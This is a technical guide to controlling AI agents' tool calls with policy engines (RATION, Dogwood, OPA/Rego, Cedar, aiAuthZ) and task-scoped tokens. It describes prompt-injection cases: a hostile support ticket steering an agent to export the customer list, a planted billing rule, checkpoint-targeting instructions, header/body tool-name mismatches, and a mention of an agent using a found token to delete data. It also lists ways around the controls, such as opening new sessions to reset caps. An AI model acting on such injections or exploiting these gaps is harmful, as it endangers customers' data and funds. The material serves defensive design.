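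Attackers who know the defence do better. Du and colleagues let two automated methods revise their planted text for up to 200 runs per telecom task, with feedback on what RATION had blocked. The attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with the other. Every success involved a change to a tool's description. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule that led the agent to tell the user a bill was $80.00 after correctly looking it up as $75.89. No limit on calls could have caught this, because the error was in the agent's answer. When Du and colleagues restored the original tool descriptions before each run, the success rate fell to 1.2% for both methods.

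One handwritten attack targeted the pause itself, instructing the agent to answer yes and repeat the call if a checkpoint asked whether the action was necessary. It succeeded in 0.6% of runs with the defence and only 9.0% without it, so it was a weak test.

RATION also depends on having past runs that resemble the new task. In the tests, these were attack-free runs of other tasks in the same benchmark. A company's logs are less clean, and if an agent handling an earlier invoice query had followed instructions in a hostile ticket and exported the customer list, export_customers would join the list of tools for invoice queries. When Du and colleagues replaced the past tasks with invented ones, attack success barely changed, but on ASB the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. They describe RATION as a proof of concept and say that particular uses will need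 their own quantities, such as the total amount refunded.

### Rules that refer to earlier calls

Dogwood, a language that Amazon's cloud company AWS released in August 2026, lets a company write such totals as policy. It extends Cedar, an AWS policy language whose rules apply to one request at a time. A Dogwood rule can also depend on whether something happened earlier, how often it happened or what it adds up to.

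To answer, the policy engine keeps a history of events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, it records a "request" when it authorises a call, a "response" when the tool succeeds, and an "error" when the engine denies the call or the tool fails. A rule that limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 an hour could look like this:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds",
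    resource
)
when temporal {
    exists (spent: Long).
        (sum x for (x: Long), (p: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_funds"::request{
                    eventResource: resource, input.amount: x
                } && tp(p)))) == spent
        && spent > 5000
};
```

The part after "sum" adds up the amounts of all transfers the agent requested within the past hour, including the current one. If the total is above 5,000, the rule forbids the transfer. A separate rule must permit transfers, because Dogwood denies anything that no rule allows.

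Other rules can make one call depend on what an earlier call returned. AWS shows a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account it has looked up. The support company could allow send_email only to an address that read_customer has returned. It would still have to limit which customers the agent may look up, or the agent could fetch another customer's address first. A company could also use Dogwood to write ToolGuardian's rule about outside calls that follow sensitive reads.

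OPA can apply the same limits if the gateway keeps the running total and sends it with each call.

### Three transfers at once

The word "request" in the rule is important. A rule that added the current transfer to those already completed would sound more accurate, because only completed transfers have moved money. If the agent made three $2,000 transfers one after another, the totals would be $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and this rule would correctly deny the last one.

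Agents often make several calls at the same time, though. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* recounts AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive before any of them has finished:

| Transfer | Total when counting requests | Total when counting completed transfers and the current one |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000, allow | $0 + $2,000, allow |
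| B | $4,000, allow | $0 + $2,000, allow |
| C | $6,000, deny | $0 + $2,000, allow |

The rule that counts completed transfers lets $6,000 through a $5,000 cap. Counting requests prevents this as long as the engine records each request before it evaluates the next. However, failed transfers then also use up the allowance. If the bank rejects two $2,000 transfers for a technical reason, the engine denies a third attempt even though no money has moved.

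AWS also publishes a rule for single-use approvals that is open to the same error. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. Two transfers sent together after one approval would both pass, because neither has completed yet. A company that uses this pattern should also limit the number of requests.

### What rules with a memory cost

A rule based on past events is only as reliable as the record of those events. According to InfoQ, a company that runs Dogwood itself needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, and a guarantee that one customer's history never mixes with another's. The history is also sensitive because it contains the arguments of earlier calls, so the company has to decide how long to keep it. Checks can take longer as the history grows.

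AWS runs Dogwood in AgentCore, its platform for agents. AWS says the free interpreter it published in August is for trying out the language, not for production, and has since announced a local engine. A rule on AgentCore can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, so it can't enforce a monthly budget.

Cedar's formal analysis, which works out what a set of rules would allow for every possible request, also doesn't work on rules about the past. InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company can keep part of the benefit by using conditions about the past only in rules that forbid actions, because those rules can only narrow what the ordinary rules permit. If analysis of the ordinary rules proves that the support agent can never export the customer list, the proof still holds after the company adds a cap on transfers.

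The most serious weakness is that each history covers a single session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A caller who has used up $5,000 can open a new session and start again from zero. For this reason, AWS warns that its limits on the number of calls are not a security control against a determined caller. The history is also lost when the company adds or edits a rule about the past, because AgentCore then ends the open sessions.

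The agent should therefore have no control over the identifier. In the C-104 example, the support application could create the identifier when it starts the task, and the gateway could reject any other. The cap would then hold within one task, but an employee who starts ten tasks would still get a separate cap for each. The payment service should enforce any limit on the company's total daily payouts, because it receives every transfer from every session.

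## Writing the policy and placing the check

The gateway in the support example now has the facts about each call, from the employee's name to the risk score. It still needs rules for deciding from those facts whether to allow the call, ask a person, or deny it.

### The facts in one request

When the agent asks to read C-104's invoice, the gateway sends OPA this:

```json
{
  "input": {
    "agent": "spiffe://company.example/support-agent",
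    "user": "employee@company.example",
    "purpose": "Invoice-Query",
    "tool": "read_invoice",
    "arguments": {"customer": "C-104"},
    "classification": 2,
    "risk_score": 0.27,
    "task": {"tools": ["read_invoice"], "customer": "C-104"}
  }
}
```

The model chose only the tool and its arguments. The support application set the purpose and the task before the model read the ticket. The classification is 2 (confidential) because the gateway will mask the restricted bank account number. The risk score comes from the weighted formula for a single call.

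OPA also holds data that changes less often:

```json
{
  "user_tools": {
    "employee@company.example":
      ["read_invoice", "read_customer", "send_email"]
  },
  "agent_tools": {
    "spiffe://company.example/support-agent":
      ["read_invoice", "send_email", "export_customers"]
  },
  "max_level": {"Invoice-Query": 2}
}
```

The company has added send_email to the agent's list so that the agent can write to customers. The last entry sets the highest classification a call may involve for each purpose.

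### The rules

```rego
package agent.authz

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
    permitted
    input.risk_score < 0.4
}

decision := "ask" if {
    permitted
    input.risk_score >= 0.4
    input.risk_score < 0.8
}

permitted if {
    input.tool in data.user_tools[input.user]
    input.tool in data.agent_tools[input.agent]
    input.tool in input.task.tools
    arguments_match
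    is_number(input.classification)
    input.classification <= data.max_level[input.purpose]
    is_number(input.risk_score)
}

arguments_match if {
    input.tool == "read_invoice"
    input.arguments == {"customer": input.task.customer}
}

arguments_match if {
    input.tool == "send_email"
    input.arguments.to == input.task.email
    object.keys(input.arguments) == {"to", "subject", "body"}
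}
```

A rule applies only if every line between its braces holds. Rules with the same name are alternatives, so arguments_match is true if either version applies. If neither "allow" nor "ask" applies, the decision is "deny".

The first three lines of "permitted" allow a call only if the employee's, the agent's and the task's permissions all include it. The arguments must also fit the task. An invoice call may contain only the task's customer number. An email must go to the address that the application copied from C-104's record into the task, and it may have only a recipient, a subject and a body. Without this limit on fields, the hostile ticket could make the model add a "cc" field with an outside address, and a policy that checked only the "to" field would permit it.

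The "allow" and "ask" rules must never both apply to the same call. If somebody changed the first threshold to "<= 0.4", a call that scored exactly 0.4 would satisfy both, and OPA would return an error instead of a decision. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Reference* lists Rego's "else" keyword for ordered rules. Using "else" avoids the error because OPA then tries the outcomes in order.

### Two calls worked by hand

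Suppose the agent reads C-104's invoice and then, following the ticket, tries to export all customers to an outside address:

| Condition | Read C-104's invoice | Export all customers |
|---|---|---|
| The employee may use the tool | yes | no |
| The agent may use the tool | yes | yes |
| The task includes the tool | yes | no |
| The arguments match the task | yes | no |
| The classification is within the limit | yes, 2 ≤ 2 | yes, 2 ≤ 2 |
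| Risk score | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Decision | allow | deny |

For the read, "permitted" is true and 0.27 is below 0.4, so OPA returns "allow". For the export, any one of the three failures is enough to make "permitted" false, so neither decision rule applies and OPA returns the default.

The export's score is only 0.77 because the finance team uses the same agent for its monthly export, so the call isn't unusual. Based on the score alone, OPA would have returned "ask", and a busy employee might have approved the export.

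If the employee had asked the agent to email C-104 about the invoice, the task would also contain send_email and the address on file. That email would score 0.62, so OPA would return "ask", and the gateway would hold the message while the employee checked it.

### How rules and data reach OPA

Operators usually package the rules and data in a compressed file called a bundle and put it on a server. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how OPA downloads new versions and applies them without a restart. In its example, OPA checks every 10 to 20 seconds. If an administrator removes send_email from the agent's list, the agent can keep sending email until the next download. If a company runs several copies of OPA, they may also return different decisions for a short time. Facts that belong to one task, such as C-104's email address, should therefore be included in the request.

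A company can sign its bundles so that nobody can slip in a rule that allows exports. OPA then checks each new bundle against a key it already has. If the check fails, OPA keeps using the old bundle and reports an error. This is sensible when an attacker has altered the new bundle, but if the administrator's own signing step has broken, the permission they tried to remove stays in force until somebody reads the error. OPA can also save a bundle to disk and start from that copy when the server is unreachable, which keeps the gateway working, though its rules may be out of date.

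A wrong file name causes a failure that is harder to notice. OPA loads data only from files called data.json or data.yaml. If somebody names the permissions file permissions.json, every lookup in the invoice policy comes back empty and OPA denies every call. In a policy that listed only blocked addresses, the same mistake would silently remove the blocks.

According to Open Policy Agent's *REST API Reference*, a caller can also add, change or remove policies through OPA's REST API at any time, although by default OPA protects whatever came from a bundle. The agent must not be able to reach that API.

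### When a field is missing

If the scoring component crashes and the request arrives without a risk score, Rego treats the missing field as "undefined", and a line that depends on it doesn't hold. "Permitted" therefore fails, so the policy returns its default, "deny". Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends setting a default so that the caller always gets a definite answer.

Without the default, OPA would return no decision. The reply would have no "result" field, as Styra documents. A gateway that blocks a call only when the reply contains the word "deny" would let this one through. The developer anderseknert (2022), in *Warn when input attributes is missing in /v1/data body*, described new users who get an empty reply because they leave out the "input" wrapper around the facts.

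A null value behaves differently from a missing one. Rego can compare values of different types, and it sorts null before every number, so `null < 0.4` is true. If the scoring component sent null when it failed, a policy without the `is_number` lines would treat the call as safe.

Negation is harder to get right. Suppose the company allows email to any address that isn't on a blocklist:

```rego
allow if not blocked(lower(input.arguments.to))
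```

If the call has no "to" field, Open Policy Agent (OPA) normally tries to compute the lower-case address before it applies "not". That computation fails, so the rule fails and the call isn't allowed. OPA 1.17 added an optional import, future.keywords.not, which puts the entire computation inside the negation. With the import, the missing address makes "not" succeed, and the rule allows the call.

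The project recommends the import wherever a policy uses "not", and it improves rules that deny. With the import, a rule that denies email to any address "not approved" also denies the call when the address is missing, where previously it did nothing. But anyone adding the import to an existing policy should check every "allow" rule that contains "not" and make sure it tests that the field exists. The invoice policy avoids the problem by stating only what must be true.

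### A gateway whose text and code disagree

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* presents a small working system for agents that change cloud infrastructure. An agent calls one MCP tool, apply_infra, and names a plan, which is a file of proposed changes. The rest happens outside the agent:

1. The gateway checks the format of the request and sends the facts to OPA.
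2. If OPA allows the change, the gateway puts a job in a queue.
3. A short-lived program called a runner takes the job and creates a temporary namespace, which is a separate area in a cluster of machines.
4. The runner applies the changes and deletes the namespace, even if the job fails.

The best part of the design is that the agent never holds a credential for the infrastructure. A runner that exists for only one job also leaves little behind for a later job to misuse. But InfoQ acknowledges that the sample code doesn't yet give the runner its own account with narrow permissions, so the runner's access may still be broad while it exists.

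The OPA policy has four conditions. The program sre-bot may change any environment, while deploy-bot may change only development and staging. The plan's hash, a fingerprint of its contents, must be on a list, and the plan must not be destructive. According to InfoQ's text, changes are allowed only from Monday to Friday, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC.

The code tests the hour in New York. For a Wednesday in July, the promise and the code compare like this:

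| Time of request | Time in New York | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 UTC | 06:00 | allow | deny |
| 14:00 UTC | 10:00 | allow | allow |
| 20:00 UTC | 16:00 | deny | allow |

In winter the gap grows by an hour. The code also takes the weekday from the server's local clock. On a server set to Tokyo time, 20:00 UTC on a Sunday is already Monday morning, but it is still Sunday afternoon in New York. Both conditions hold, so the policy allows a change on the weekend.

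The check for destructive plans looks only at whether the file name ends in "-destroy.plan". Renaming the file gets it past the check, and even without renaming, a plan called app-update.plan can pass and delete a production database. A better rule would use the plan's contents. OpenTofu, which applies the plans, can list every resource a plan changes and how, so the gateway could send that list to OPA, and the policy could refuse any plan that deletes something.

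The hash fails to limit the agent to plans on the list. In InfoQ's text, the gateway computes the hash, but the code uses the hash that the agent supplied, so an agent could name one plan and send the hash of another. The runner's command doesn't name a plan either. It applies whatever configuration is in its working directory, so even a perfect policy would check a different change from the one the runner makes.

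InfoQ describes the code as a reference implementation, not a hardened product, and acknowledges that nothing ties the approved hash to what the runner executes. The time zone error is harder to notice because the rule looks reasonable and works for part of every working day.

### Tests for a policy

InfoQ suggests testing the policy by sending app-destroy.plan and expecting a refusal. The policy passes that test because the file has the name the code looks for. A tester who had read only a description of what the policy should do might have tried a destructive plan with an ordinary name, or a request at 20:00 UTC, and quickly found both errors. Whoever writes the tests should therefore work from that description, without looking at the code.

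OPA runs any rule whose name starts with "test_", and the keyword "with" substitutes a made-up request. For the invoice policy, with the request shown earlier stored under the name "read", three tests could be:

```rego
test_own_invoice if {
    authz.decision == "allow" with input as read
}

test_other_invoice if {
    changed := object.union(read, {"arguments": {"customer": "C-105"}})
    authz.decision == "deny" with input as changed
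}

test_null_score if {
    changed := object.union(read, {"risk_score": null})
    authz.decision == "deny" with input as changed
}
```

Each refusal test starts from a request that the policy allows and changes one fact. Otherwise, under a policy that denies by default, a test with a misspelt field name could get "deny" and pass without testing the intended rule. Useful tests also cover scores just below and exactly at each threshold, requests with each field left out in turn, and an email with an extra recipient.

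Tests should run again whenever OPA itself changes. InfoQ's listing leaves out the "if" before each rule's conditions, which OPA 1.0 made mandatory in December 2024, according to Open Policy Agent (2025). A current OPA rejects such rules with the parse error shown in HashiCorp's *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors*. The change to "not" is more dangerous because the policy still loads but gives a different answer.

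### Rego and Cedar

Tests cover only the requests somebody thought of. Cedar, the AWS language that Dogwood extends, gives up some of Rego's flexibility so that software can check a policy against every possible request.

Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes Rego as extending Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, to nested documents such as JSON. A Rego rule can return any value, including "ask", a list of fields to mask or a condition for a database query. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so in the invoice example the gateway would have to query it twice, once to check whether the call may run immediately and once to check whether it may run after approval. Cedar also has no loops. Each of its rules either permits or forbids, and Cedar denies a request if no rule permits it or if any matching rule forbids it, regardless of the order of the rules.

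These limits allow Cedar's tools to translate a policy into mathematical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, the kind of software Progent uses to compare policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application whose one rule let people see their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer split this into three tidier rules, one of which blocked access to private files. The tool reported that the new rules were less permissive because owners could no longer open their own private photos. AWS has proved that the translation is correct, so an "equivalent" result holds for all requests and a reported difference is always real.

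Changes that widen access are more dangerous. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop that discounts orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited editions. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which was previously denied the discount, now gets it. A comparison of the old and new policies labels the new one "more permissive" before it goes live.

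Analysis alone wouldn't have caught InfoQ's time zone error, because a rule that tests New York time is internally consistent. The tool can find the error only if somebody also writes the UTC rule and compares the two. It also can't detect false facts, such as a wrong customer number that the model supplied for a task.

AWS says Cedar's evaluation time grows in proportion to the input in common cases, which rules out the occasional very slow policy. Where the engine runs probably affects speed more than its policy language does. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for a policy decision on the gateway's own machine and cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a competing system that consults a registry in the cloud. Model calls in the same tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The 0.03 milliseconds can't include the network trip to the gateway, and it seems too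 short for the two encrypted database writes that Kodathala also counts as part of a decision. Even so, a difference of a few milliseconds between Rego and Cedar would be negligible next to the model's response time. The final part of the testing work measures OPA's own delay.

Rego is the better choice for a company that needs masks, row filters and three-way answers, but the company should plan for tests. Cedar suits a company whose rules only permit or forbid calls, especially if several teams edit the rules.

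### How AgentCore uses Cedar

AgentCore's gateway checks every tool call against Cedar rules. A rule for the invoice example could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Invoices___read_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("task_customer") &&
  context.input.customer == principal.getTag("task_customer")
};
```

The tag comes from a claim in the user's signed token, so the model can't alter it. The customer number under "context.input" comes from the model's tool call. Like the Rego policy, the rule compares an untrusted value with a trusted one. The company would first have to add the task's customer number to the token.

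AgentCore reads the descriptions of the available MCP tools and builds a schema that lists each tool and its parameters. A rule that misspells "customer" as "custmer" then fails before anyone can use it. In Rego, the same typo in an input field would produce an undefined value. When an administrator attaches rules to the gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set and rejects it if it finds certain logical errors. For example, one rule might permit refunds under $100 for gold customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so no gold customer could get a refund.

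Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model translate it into Cedar. The schema check and the analysis then catch invented tool names and rules that permit everything or nothing, but not a wrong number in an otherwise sensible rule. If the administrator wrote "$100" and the model wrote 1000, the policy is still valid, so a person still has to read the result.

When an agent requests the list of tools, the AgentCore gateway also hides any that the rules would always deny. This makes accidental calls less likely and gives the model less text to process, but the gateway still has to check each call and block the forbidden ones. A hostile ticket can mention export_customers by name, so AWS overstates the protection when it argues that a model can't try to call a hidden tool.

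### Where the check can run

A company can check calls in the agent's own program, at a gateway or in the service that holds the data.

| Place | What the check can use | How a call can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | the whole task and conversation | an attacker who controls the program skips the check |
| Gateway | user, task and arguments | the agent reaches the tool another way |
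| Service | the actual record and its owner | the call is within the user's rights but outside the task |

A check inside the agent's program is quick and needs no extra machine. Progent and CaMeL work this way, and they did well in tests where the attacker could only plant text. But if an agent can run shell commands, it may be able to edit the file that contains its own rules. AWS also objects that checks written separately into many tools are hard to audit.

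A service receives every request for its data, whichever route the request took, and it has facts that the gateway may lack, such as who owns an invoice. It usually has no record of why the employee wants the invoice, unless the token includes the reason. It makes sense to check the task at the gateway and the user's own rights again at the service. The agent's program can run the same rules to warn the model early that a call won't work.

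Nobody has shown how much moving the check out of the agent's program improves safety. Kodathala argues for moving it but didn't test aiAuthZ against CaMeL or Progent on the same benchmark, and calls that comparison the natural next step.

### Not taking the runtime's word for the user

A gateway outside the agent must still identify the user. The runtime, the program that runs the agent and forwards its calls, could send the employee's name. But an attacker who controls the runtime could send the finance director's name instead.

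aiAuthZ never accepts the runtime's claim about the user. Each person has a secret key, and the application they type into uses it to sign every message:

1. The signature covers the user's name, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a random number that nobody may use twice.
2. The gateway checks that the message is at most 300 seconds old, that the signature is correct and that the random number is new.
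3. The session then belongs to that user, and the gateway rejects messages in it from anyone else.
4. Every tool call has to carry the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and applies that person's permissions.

Text that appears to come from the owner therefore changes nothing. Kodathala compared three designs on nine incidents reconstructed from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers attacked live agents for two weeks. aiAuthZ blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the sender blocked only four, because it couldn't distinguish the owner from a stranger who asked for the same permitted tool. A version with delegation tokens but no rules about arguments blocked none. Kodathala built both weaker versions as simplified copies of other systems, so the results show what each component contributes but are weak evidence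 about those systems.

Another test ran eight attacks against each of 15 models. The models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and with the gateway no attack reached a tool. That result follows from the set-up, since the attacks needed owner-only tools and the gateway had information showing that the caller wasn't the owner.

The signatures don't help against the ticket in the support example, because the employee really did send the message. Rules about the task and its arguments have to stop the injected instruction. In aiAuthZ's trial on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rule was a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the attacker wanted, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. Without the gateway, the attack hadn't succeeded against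 either model, so on these tasks the list reduced task completion without preventing any successful attack.

The scheme also depends on where the user's signing key is stored. A coding agent on an employee's laptop might find the key there, as PocketOS's agent found its token, and could then sign its own messages so that they pass as verified.

### The tool's name in a header

A gateway has to check the same request that the tool will carry out. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has required a header that repeats the tool's name outside the message body, and the two names can differ. If an attacker puts read_invoice in the header and export_customers in the body, a gateway that reads only the header allows the call, and a server that reads only the body runs the export.

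The Model Context Protocol specification requires any server that reads the body to reject a request whose header doesn't match it. Older servers don't make that comparison, so a gateway that applies rules to headers should also check the protocol version and refuse calls that use an earlier version or don't state one.

A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers, which would let the gateway see an email's recipient. Those values still come from the model, and the specification forbids trusting them for security decisions. Every proxy on the way can also read and log them, so the specification advises against copying passwords or personal data. It is reasonable for the gateway to refuse a call based on a header before reading the body, but never to approve one that way. In the support example, the gateway has to read the body anyway because the policy compares every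 argument with the task.

### Calls that miss the gateway

Many agent programs come with their own tools for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. Kodathala connected two such programs to the gateway and left the built-in tools on. Even with no attacker involved, the model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies, each stronger than the one before. A script can read the agent's configuration and raise an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway and block the agent from the host's files. Or the gateway can keep all the passwords and keys, so that the agent writes only a placeholder, such as the name of the invoice database's key, and the gateway fills in the real value after approving the call. A call that bypasses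 the gateway then fails because it has no real credential.

In the PocketOS case, the script might well have passed, because running commands is a coding agent's job. The closed network would have stopped the deletion command from reaching Railway. Keeping credentials at the gateway would have worked only if somebody had also removed the old token from the user's disk.

aiAuthZ has a gap of its own here. By default it returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to carry out the call, so a runtime that an attacker controls could ignore "deny". An optional setting makes the gateway forward the approved calls itself. A company that doesn't trust the runtime needs that setting, together with the stored credentials.

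### When the policy engine doesn't answer

If OPA crashes, times out or returns something unexpected, the gateway can either forward the call (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Failing open keeps the agents working, but it lets an attacker who can overload OPA get every call through. The gateway should fail closed for any call that changes data, sends it out or reads non-public information. The company might let agents keep reading the public price list during an outage, as long as someone has written down that exception beforehand.

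Failing closed means that every agent stops when OPA does. InfoQ warns that people bypass slow checks by calling the infrastructure directly, and sets a target of under 100 milliseconds per decision. A company can run a copy of OPA beside each gateway so that one crash doesn't stop every agent.

Most accidental failures of this kind are probably a line of code and not an outage. InfoQ's gateway contains this check:

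```
if (!decision) return res.json(rpcError(id, 403, "Policy denied"));
```

Checking only whether the decision counts as true works when the policy returns true or false. Suppose the support company reuses the gateway with the invoice policy, which returns words. In JavaScript and TypeScript, any non-empty string counts as true, so "deny" passes the check and the gateway queues the forbidden job. The gateway should forward a call only when the answer is exactly "allow", hold it when the answer is exactly "ask", and block it in every other case, including an error, an empty reply or an unrecognised word.

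## Issuing a token for one task

After OPA allows the support agent's request for C-104's invoice, the invoice service still requires an access token. With just-in-time issuance, that token is created only when the task needs it. If the company instead kept a permanent token at the gateway, that token would have to cover every customer and task, so a leaked copy would be about as dangerous as PocketOS's token.

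### The sequence

1. The support agent's process connects to the gateway and proves its identity with its short-lived SPIFFE credential.
2. The agent proposes read_invoice for C-104. The gateway looks up the task that this process is working on and sends the facts to OPA, which returns "allow".
3. The gateway requests a token from the authorization server. It sends the employee's sign-in token, the agent's credential and the exact permission it needs, which is to read C-104's invoices. It also proves that it holds a private key.
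4. The authorization server checks both identities, compares the permission with the task authority and signs a token that lasts five minutes.
5. The gateway forwards the call with the token and a fresh signature from its private key. The invoice service checks both and returns the record.
6. The token expires, and nobody has to remember to delete it.

The comparison in step 4 is easy to leave out. Without it, the authorization server would sign whatever the gateway requests, so an attacker who took over the gateway could get a token for the whole customer list. To make the comparison, the server needs its own copy of the task authority or one that the support application has signed.

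In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes issuing the token once, when the task starts. In Silverlock's example, a nightly finance agent gets a ten-minute credential that covers a payment processor's report, two ledgers, a vendor-support function and one message to the finance channel. Issuing the token once avoids a request to the authorization server on every call, but the token has to cover everything the task might need. The policy withdraws vendor support before the agent receives the confidential report, although the original grant included it, so the program that sends the agent's calls still has to check each one.

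### Why the first credential must not open the tools

If the invoice service accepted the SPIFFE credential directly, the agent could skip the gateway, and the credential wouldn't limit it to C-104. A thief with an old copy would lose access when it expired, but a misdirected agent would keep access because its process gets new credentials for as long as it runs.

The invoice service should therefore accept only tokens that the authorization server issued for that service. It would then also reject the employee's sign-in token, which would otherwise let the agent do everything the employee is allowed to do.

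An attacker who controls the agent's process can still use the agent's identity to request tokens. But the policy engine checks each request, so the attacker gets only the access that the agent's current tasks allow.

### The token, field by field

The decoded token for the invoice could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://invoices.company.example",
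  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "jti": "b81e-4c02",
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "act": {"sub": "spiffe://company.example/support-agent"},
  "task": "7f3a-91d6",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "customer": "C-104"
  }],
  "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-gateway's-public-key"}
}
```

The times count seconds since the start of 1970, so "exp" is 300 seconds after "iat", the time of issue. The other fields each block a different misuse:

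| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| aud (audience) | using the token at the customer database or the email service |
| exp (expiry) | using a forgotten copy next week |
| sub (subject) | reading something the employee may not see |
| act (actor) | exceeding the agent's own limits, or logging the call as the employee's alone |
| task | using the token in a different task |
| authorization_details | reading C-105's invoice, or changing C-104's |
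| cnf (key binding) | using a copied token without the gateway's private key |

This works only if the invoice service checks the token's fields. If it checks only the signature and the expiry time, the same token will open C-105's invoice. The company also defined the "task" field itself, so off-the-shelf software will ignore it.

The token does not limit how often the gateway can use it within the five minutes. The service could record the token's identifier, "jti", and refuse a second use, but retrying a call that failed because of a network fault would then require a new token.

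### Rich Authorization Requests

The field "authorization_details" comes from Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), an OAuth extension from 2023. An ordinary OAuth request contains a scope such as read_invoice. With the extension, the request can contain a list of structured permissions, each with a "type" that determines which other fields it may have. The standard suggests some common fields, such as "actions", and the owner of each service defines the rest. For a payment, these fields might be the amount, currency and recipient's account.

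The authorization server must reject unknown types and any permission that doesn't fit its type's definition. If a programmer writes "custmer" for "customer", the server returns an error instead of a token for all customers. When the server does issue a token, it also lists the permissions it granted, which may be fewer than the gateway requested.

The standard defines the format but not what an "invoice" permission means. The invoice team has to define it and write the code to enforce it, which is more work than checking for a scope. The gateway should copy the customer number from the task authority, not from the model's call. Otherwise, a ticket that leads the model to request C-105's invoice could result in a correctly signed token for it.

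### Proving possession of a key

The key binding in "cnf" makes this a sender-constrained token, which works only together with a private key. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449) is one way to do this:

1. The gateway creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. When it requests a token, it includes a proof, which is a short message that contains the public key and that it has signed with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
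3. For every call, the gateway signs a new proof. This one contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The invoice service checks that the proof is recent, that its key matches the fingerprint in the token, and that the method, address and hash match the call.

WorkOS, which sells login software, calls a stolen token without the key "inert". That is true of the token alone, but an attacker may have more:

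| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The token | nothing at a service that requires proofs |
| The token and a proof copied from the same call | send another call with the same method and address until the proof is too old, unless the service remembers used proofs |
| Control of the program that holds the key | sign new proofs for as long as the token lasts, and request more tokens |
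| A hostile ticket that the agent reads | make the agent propose a call, which the gateway will sign if the policy allows it |

A copied proof can be used for a different call because, as Silverlock points out, it doesn't cover the request's body, the query or the tool's arguments. Over MCP, a client sends every tool call for a server to the same address with the same method, and the tool's name and arguments are in the body. A proof that the gateway signed for read_invoice would therefore also match a call to export_customers on the same server. In the example, the export would still be blocked because the token doesn't allow it, but with a broad token it would succeed.

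The same gap matters inside the gateway. If a program could change the customer number after OPA's decision, the proof would still be valid. Silverlock's remedy is to freeze the whole request, check that copy against the policy, and send exactly the same copy to the service.

### Binding a token to a session

A session-bound token is valid only within one run of an agent. The "task" field is meant to set this limit, but a service can enforce it only if it can reliably tell which run a call comes from.

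When the gateway compares the session identifier in a caller's header with the one in the token, a match proves only that the caller could read the token. The authorization server signs the token but usually doesn't encrypt it, so a thief can decode it and copy the identifier into the header. If callers may also invent the identifier, they can open a new session whenever they want, as with Dogwood's spending caps.

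The support application should therefore create a long random identifier when it starts the run, and record which process the run belongs to. The gateway can then recognise the process by its authenticated connection and look up the identifier without asking the agent. A stronger method is to create a new key pair for each run and destroy the private key when the run ends. A token copied into another run then fails because that run has a different key. A gateway that uses one key for all its agents lacks this protection.

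MCP no longer has a session to bind to, because Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions and their identifier in July. A server that needs to keep data between calls now creates a handle, such as a shopping cart number, and the client sends it back as an ordinary tool argument. The model can see and choose such arguments, so a hostile ticket could get it to send somebody else's handle. The protocol's security guidance says that servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and suggests storing the data under the user's name from the verified token. This prevents one employee's agent from opening another employee's cart, but the agent could still open a cart from the same employee's other task unless the server also stores the data under the task's identifier.

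### Transaction tokens inside the company

The invoice service may need a ledger and a customer database to answer one call. If it passed the access token on to them, either could use it to read invoices. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate token for these internal calls. The first service exchanges the access token for a transaction token at a central issuer, and every later service receives that transaction token unchanged.

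In one example, a customer logs in with face recognition and orders 100 Microsoft shares. The transaction token lasts six minutes and contains the action, the stock, the quantity and the customer's VIP status, which the issuer added. A compromised intermediate service can't change 100 shares to 10,000 without invalidating the signature. The issuer must also keep the new token's scope within that of the token it received, whereas RFC 8693 leaves that restriction to each company.

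Transaction tokens also have weaknesses. Their audience is the company's whole trust domain, meaning all the systems under one security policy, so a token captured at the ledger also passes the audience check at the customer database. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens don't resist replay. Services can reject a transaction identifier they have already seen, and the caller can't pick a new one because the issuer creates it. But if the support agent and the billing agent both read C-104's invoice in one transaction, this check would block the second read. The check also fails when several copies of a service don't share a record of the identifiers they have seen.

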